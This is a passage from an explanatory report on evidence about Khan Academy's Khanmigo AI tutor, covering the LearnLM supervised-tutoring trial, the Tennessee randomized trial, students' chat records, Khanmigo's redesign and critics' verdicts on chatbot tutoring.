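Within a few months, Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo handled student thinking, as Meyer acknowledged in an update that April. By the time of Jansepar's talk, the tutor received the student's submitted answer along with the problem and solution. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Change Schools & Change How We Test Students*, DiCerbo told Toppo (2025) that Meyer's criticisms often matched discussions inside Khan Academy and led to changes. She said her team was still working on the balance between giving help and asking questions.

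Later experiments extend Meyer's idea by telling the tutor about work the student did before the current problem, with mildly encouraging results. Besides testing mastery levels and recent attempts, Khan Academy tried giving the tutor a log of the student's conversations, which made no measurable difference at first. After staff converted the log to plain text and included the past 24 hours of chats about the same skill, cognitive engagement rose by about 5 percent.

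These tests support Meyer's broader point that a tutor should know what a student can do, but they don't address his specific complaint. A list of right and wrong attempts doesn't help the tutor notice that the "+ 4" is correct and the "3/2" is upside down. None of the measures that Udeshi and colleagues describe directly checks whether the tutor builds on the correct part of an answer.

### When questions outlast a student's patience

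Human tutors also know when to stop asking questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools that shows how often this matters. In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi, a maths learning platform, tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old. When they got a question wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 got a tutor in a chat window. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM was instructed to be Socratic and not reveal the answer, and one of 17 experienced tutors checked each of its messages before the student saw it.

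The tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. Pacing was the most common reason for stepping in, accounting for 44.3 percent of edits, or roughly one draft in nine. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One tutor described students who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it.

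Students who worked with LearnLM supervised by a human tutor got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent after a human tutor alone and 56.2 percent after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Even a tie would be impressive, but the result depended on the supervising tutors as well as the model. Khanmigo sends its replies without a human checking them first, so nobody can step in when a student gets frustrated.

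A fixed limit on questions is a crude substitute for a tutor's judgment, but it may work fairly well. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, participants received the correct answer, a standard explanation, that explanation plus one written for their own mistake, or a Socratic chat with an AI tutor. If a participant still hadn't written a correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave the correct one and explained why it was right.

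Participants in the Socratic group corrected 64 percent of their errors during the chat. On test questions like the ones they had practised, they scored 0.24 SD higher than the two groups that received only explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, even though it took them 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups. The researchers had predicted no learning benefit, which makes the result more convincing, but it only just reached statistical significance and did not extend to the other test questions. The explanation groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. The participants were also paid adults, who had more reason to keep answering than a teenager with homework. Still, the experiment gives some support to Khan's approach when the tutor eventually gives the answer.

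### The models behind Khanmigo

Khanmigo now uses several models for different jobs. In experiments published in August 2026, Udeshi and colleagues moved both the main tutor and the Math Agent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For maths problems that students bring from elsewhere, OpenAI's o3-mini works out a solution and hints for the tutor, and Khan Academy tested the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for sorting incoming requests. Google's Gemini generates the interactive diagrams and teachers' practice questions that Khan Academy announced for the 2026 school year in *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*. Khan Academy's list of companies that process data for its AI features also includes Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenRouter, but does not show which model does what.

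Khan Academy does not appear to have named a newer main tutoring model since the August paper. In *Update Khanmigo's AI Model*, a post on its support forum, a user says that Khanmigo identifies itself as GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence because chatbots often misidentify the model they run on. The user calls GPT-4.1 "extremely old" and points out that OpenAI sells a newer, more capable model for less.

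The user has a point. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 nearly eliminated giveaways during the test, before anyone had adapted the instructions to the new model, and a current model might follow the instructions even better. But Udeshi and colleagues warn that newer models are not always better tutors, partly because models differ in how much help they give. Khan Academy would have to test whether students learned more from a newer model.

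## 2024 to 2026: what students did with the tutor, and how Khan changed it

Khan Academy ran those experiments inside conversations that students had already started, and most students seldom started one. In April 2026 Khan told Matt Barnum of Chalkbeat, an education news site, that for a lot of students Khanmigo "was a non-event". In WSB-TV's reprint of Barnum's story, *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Khan compares this to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to come to him for help. Some would, he said, but most wouldn't. DiCerbo added that a chatbot can respond only to what students ask, and that students "aren't great at asking questions well".

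The same month, Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reported that "only around 15% of students who have access to Khanmigo engage with it". The post gives no time period and doesn't define "engage", so the figure could describe a typical week or a whole school year, and it's unclear whether a student who typed one word would count. The post also mentions an average of 269,000 interactions each weekday, but that doesn't clarify the figure without the number of students who had access. The 15 percent is only a rough sign of low use. Much better data came from Tennessee four months later.

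### The Tennessee trial

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a randomized trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were behind in maths and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. This produced 53 grade groups, 28 with Khan Academy and 25 without.

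The other grades carried on as before, often using other maths software such as IXL or Zearn. Four schools used no software in these sessions, four used only software, and ten combined software with other teaching. None of the software included an AI tutor that students could talk to. The trial therefore compares a package (Khan Academy's exercises plus Khanmigo) with whatever the schools were already doing.

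Students assigned to Khan Academy practised on it for about 30 minutes a week and made slightly larger gains in maths:

| | Year one | Year two | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone assigned, in SD per school year | 0.020 ± 0.07 | 0.084 ± 0.08 | 0.062 ± 0.07 |
| Share of terms they spent in remedial maths | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect of a full year's participation, in SD | 0.024 | 0.142 | 0.089 |

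The margins are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals. A gain of 0.084 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Even that gain is uncertain, because the interval for year two nearly reaches zero. The difference between the two years could easily be due to chance. Oreopoulos and Low had also registered the state's annual maths test as a main outcome and plan to add those results once they are final.

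The gain was cheap, though, because the licence cost about $15 per student per year and the schools were already staffing the sessions. Oreopoulos and Low cite gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations from intensive human tutoring, which costs several thousand dollars per student.

### Khan's reading of the result

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan chooses 0.14 SD as "the number I want to anchor on" and thinks that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the benefit. The researchers calculated 0.14 by division, not, as he says, by isolating the students who stayed in the remedial program for the whole second year.

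By spring 2026, about 40 percent of the students in the trial had left remedial maths, generally because their scores had improved. The researchers kept them in the results, so the 0.084 average includes many students who were no longer using Khan Academy in these sessions. If the program helps students only while they are in it, the effect during the roughly 60 percent of terms they spent there would be about 0.14 (0.084 divided by 0.6).

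This calculation is standard, but it adds no evidence because it increases the margin of error along with the estimate. The interval around 0.14 runs from just above zero to about 0.28. The assumption behind the calculation may also be wrong, because a student who left in December could still have been benefiting in April from what she learned in the autumn. In that case, 0.14 is too high. Khan argues that the figure could have been higher if the students who left had stayed and kept improving at the same rate, but the trial can't show whether they would have.

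The comparison Khan describes would have been unfair to his own product because, if Khan Academy works, it lifts some students out of remedial maths, and comparing only those who remain leaves out its biggest successes. When Oreopoulos and Low restricted the results to students still in remedial classes, across both years, the effect was 0.039 SD per term, almost the same as the 0.040 for all students.

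Khan's argument about the control group is stronger. Outperforming the software and teaching that schools already use is harder than outperforming nothing, and districts need that comparison when they decide what to buy.

### What students typed

For year two, the researchers could match 563 students' messages to the exercises they were working on. Ninety-six percent of these students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised. The median student sent a message in just 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. When students did write in such sessions, they typically sent three messages.

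| What the message contained | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

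The 14.5 percent is hard to interpret, though it looks bad for a tutor meant to make students reason. A Socratic tutor asks many short questions, and the natural reply to "what is the slope?" is a number. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a bare answer could show minimal effort or could be what Khanmigo's design invites, and that their data can't separate the two.

One of their own examples suggests that the category of bare answers includes some real thinking. Khanmigo asks a student how they got 48, and the student types "6 x 8". That reply would satisfy a human tutor, because it explains where the 48 came from and shows that the student found the area of a rectangle when the problem is about a triangle.

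So the breakdown probably understates how much students were thinking when they used Khanmigo. The finding that they usually didn't use it still holds, since 47,000 of the 56,362 sessions with a mistake contained no messages.

### Did Khanmigo add anything?

The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't support a conclusion as strong as Barshay's, that Khanmigo "didn't add anything" to the benefit of Khan Academy practice. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared their results with an earlier study of Khan Academy by Taryn Eames and colleagues, which did not randomly assign students. Eames and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice over a year, or 0.0086 SD in the classes that used their practice time most efficiently. The Tennessee figure, 0.0072 SD, falls between the two.

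These numbers are similar, but the margin of error around the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015, so Khanmigo may have added nothing or made each hour considerably more valuable. Eames and colleagues also found smaller gains per hour among weaker students, so 0.0047 may be too high a benchmark for a remedial class. Close supervision could explain the difference as well as Khanmigo could.

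The researchers also found that, among students who had Khanmigo, those who chatted more gained slightly more in learning, but the link disappeared when they accounted for how many skills each student had mastered. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because if Khanmigo helped students master skills, adjusting for mastered skills would hide that benefit.

The best reason to doubt that Khanmigo contributed much is that students used it so little. Those few conversations would have needed a very large effect to move the average.

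### Did its refusals drive students away?

Barshay also suggests why use was low. Many students tried to get the answer, and when Khanmigo refused and asked questions, they "largely stopped using it". If so, the central rule of Khan's design, that the tutor should not give students the answer, caused the low use.

Kristen Musall teaches geometry at Hobart High School in Indiana, one of the first schools to try Khanmigo. She told Barnum that her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give away the answer. She no longer uses it in class. Her superintendent, Peggy Buffington, sees the refusals as a strength and says students have got much better at asking Khanmigo questions.

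But Oreopoulos and Low don't report testing whether refusals drove students away. They could probably test this with the message records, by comparing how soon students came back after a refusal with how soon they came back after getting the help they wanted. Their figures are weak evidence against Barshay's account. Among students still in remedial maths, weekly chats held steady at about 2.6 from autumn to spring of the second year, while practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week, so chats per minute of practice fell by only about an eighth. However, some of these students had used Khanmigo the year before and may have given up on it before the message records began.

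Requests for the answer were also fairly uncommon. They made up at most about one message in eight, the share of the whole low-effort category, which also includes "idk" and other ways of giving up. One message in that category, as the researchers paraphrase it, was "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again". It suggests a different problem, that the student had no reason to want help, Socratic or otherwise.

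### The redesign

Khan Academy had decided to rebuild the product well before these results came out. According to its *Built in the Open*, Khan Academy made the decision in January 2025 after closely examining its own data, then tried the new version with about 5,100 students in five American districts during the 2025–26 school year. Classes across the United States began moving to it in late June 2026. Khan Academy plans to move the last countries, including India and Brazil, in early 2027.

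The new version relaxes the original ban on giving answers. Khan Academy now says the ban "came from the right place" but "needed more nuance". How much help Khanmigo gives depends on whether the student has tried the problem.

In the earlier example, 10 − 2(x + 3) = 14, a student who asks for help before trying the problem gets what Barshay calls "little more than a hint and a pep talk". Suppose the student then forgets to multiply the 3 by −2, as before, and submits x = −½. In the old version, the student had to ask Khanmigo about the mistake. Now Khanmigo appears automatically and offers to work through the problem, and it can explain directly that the −2 multiplies both terms in the bracket. This doesn't count as giving away the answer, because the student has already submitted an attempt.

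Khanmigo also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, so they no longer have to come up with a question themselves. Khan acknowledges that students can still ignore it. Schools can also still turn the AI off. Khan told Barshay that he plans to let a problem students redo with Khanmigo's help after a mistake count toward the correct answers they need. That would give the student who saw "no point" in trying again a reason to do so.

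Before the redesign, Khan Academy had already tried simply putting the tutor in front of students. On January 29, 2026, while the Tennessee trial was still running, it changed the existing version so that the chat opened by default shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages, either in general or after mistakes, or in how many they sent once they started. If the redesign does better, it will probably be because of when Khanmigo offers help, what kind of help it offers, or what students get for accepting it.

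Khan Academy has not shown that it does better. In its account of the pilot, Khan Academy quotes enthusiastic administrators and a student who likes the confetti, but doesn't report how often the students used Khanmigo or how much they learned.

### An experiment with help after mistakes

The closest thing to a test of the new approach used a different tutor. In March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district one class period on NUMI, maths software the researchers had built (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). A random half of the students had an AI tutor. In a separate random split, half had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

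Without the AI, a student who made a mistake saw a worked solution and could skim it. The AI version led the student through the solution step by step after the first mistake, without waiting to be asked. After later mistakes, it alternated between showing the solution and guiding the student step by step.

Among students who had to answer three questions correctly in a row, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed 0.96 fewer attempts to get back to a correct answer, but took 2.88 minutes longer. The AI also affected which students made mistakes, so these comparisons are less reliable than those from the unaided test students took a week later. On the test question that matched their main exercise, 40.2 percent of the AI group were correct, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it. The two groups did essentially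 the same on a topic they hadn't practised.

An advantage of about 3 points is small and just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.065). It is still respectable for one class period, since practising the exercise at all added only about 4 points. Oreopoulos said in FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* that AI "has a little bit of benefit".

Neither part of the design did much alone. When students could move on freely, the AI had almost no effect on the later test. Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule made students 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three in a row on the main exercise, but they didn't remember more a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the rule gives students a reason to use help, because they will have to solve the next question on their own. Khan's planned credit might work similarly, though a student could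 also click through Khanmigo's help just to collect it.

### A bad version or a bad idea?

Khan disagrees that AI tutoring has failed. He says that the first version "did not change student learning as much as many of us hoped", and he mainly blames how Khan Academy attached it to the exercises. The tutor was available alongside the practice, but students had to recognise that they needed help and work out what to ask.

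Punya Mishra, who writes about technology and education, thinks better integration misses the point. In *Why Sal Khan't*, he describes an old television interview in which Khan explains how he learns a new subject. Khan reads widely, draws timelines, chases questions that the textbooks skip, and phones friends who know more than he does. He does all this to make a video. His students watch the video, and Khanmigo helps them absorb it, but they don't make anything of their own. Mishra argues that they have no purpose to carry them through the hard parts, so he isn't surprised that they type "IDK".

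Dan Meyer, whose earlier criticisms had helped improve Khanmigo's questions, also thinks the idea of a chatbot tutor is finished. *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* traces how Khanmigo began as a small icon in the corner of the screen, later offered help a second after the page loaded, and then became a chat that is always on. Meyer asks why Khan Academy had to keep pushing it at students if it was as useful as Khan said. He also lists Khanmigo's advantages, including early access to GPT-4 and large subsidies for schools to buy it, and doubts that any other chatbot tutor will succeed where it did not.

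Use of other AI tutors is also low. Susanna Loeb, who runs a centre for tutoring research at Stanford, says in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low". This makes it harder for Khan to attribute Khanmigo's low use to the placement of its chat window.

But students' reluctance to use something is a poor measure of whether it would help them. They barely use Khan Academy's exercises on their own either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a median of only a few hours a year among American users. When schools in Tennessee set aside time for the exercises, students did them and their scores rose a little. Neither those students nor the ones who used NUMI were making anything, so the kind of purpose Mishra describes can't be necessary for every gain, though it may well be necessary for the much larger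 ones Khan promised.

The NUMI result gives Khan some support, since a change in design seems to have made an AI tutor slightly useful. It also supports his critics considerably, because NUMI did not depend on students seeking out a conversation and gave them a reason to pay attention.

### What Khan kept and what he gave up

Khan still wants students to attempt a problem before they get much help, and wants adults to oversee their chats. He no longer assumes that students will seek help from a tutor once they have one, and he has dropped the blanket rule against giving answers.

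Khan has also lowered his expectations. In his 2023 TED talk he said AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". Three years later he told Barnum that he saw AI as only "part of the solution", and that "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems". After the Tennessee results, he told Chalkbeat that they strongly highlighted "how much motivation matters", which he said would not surprise educators.
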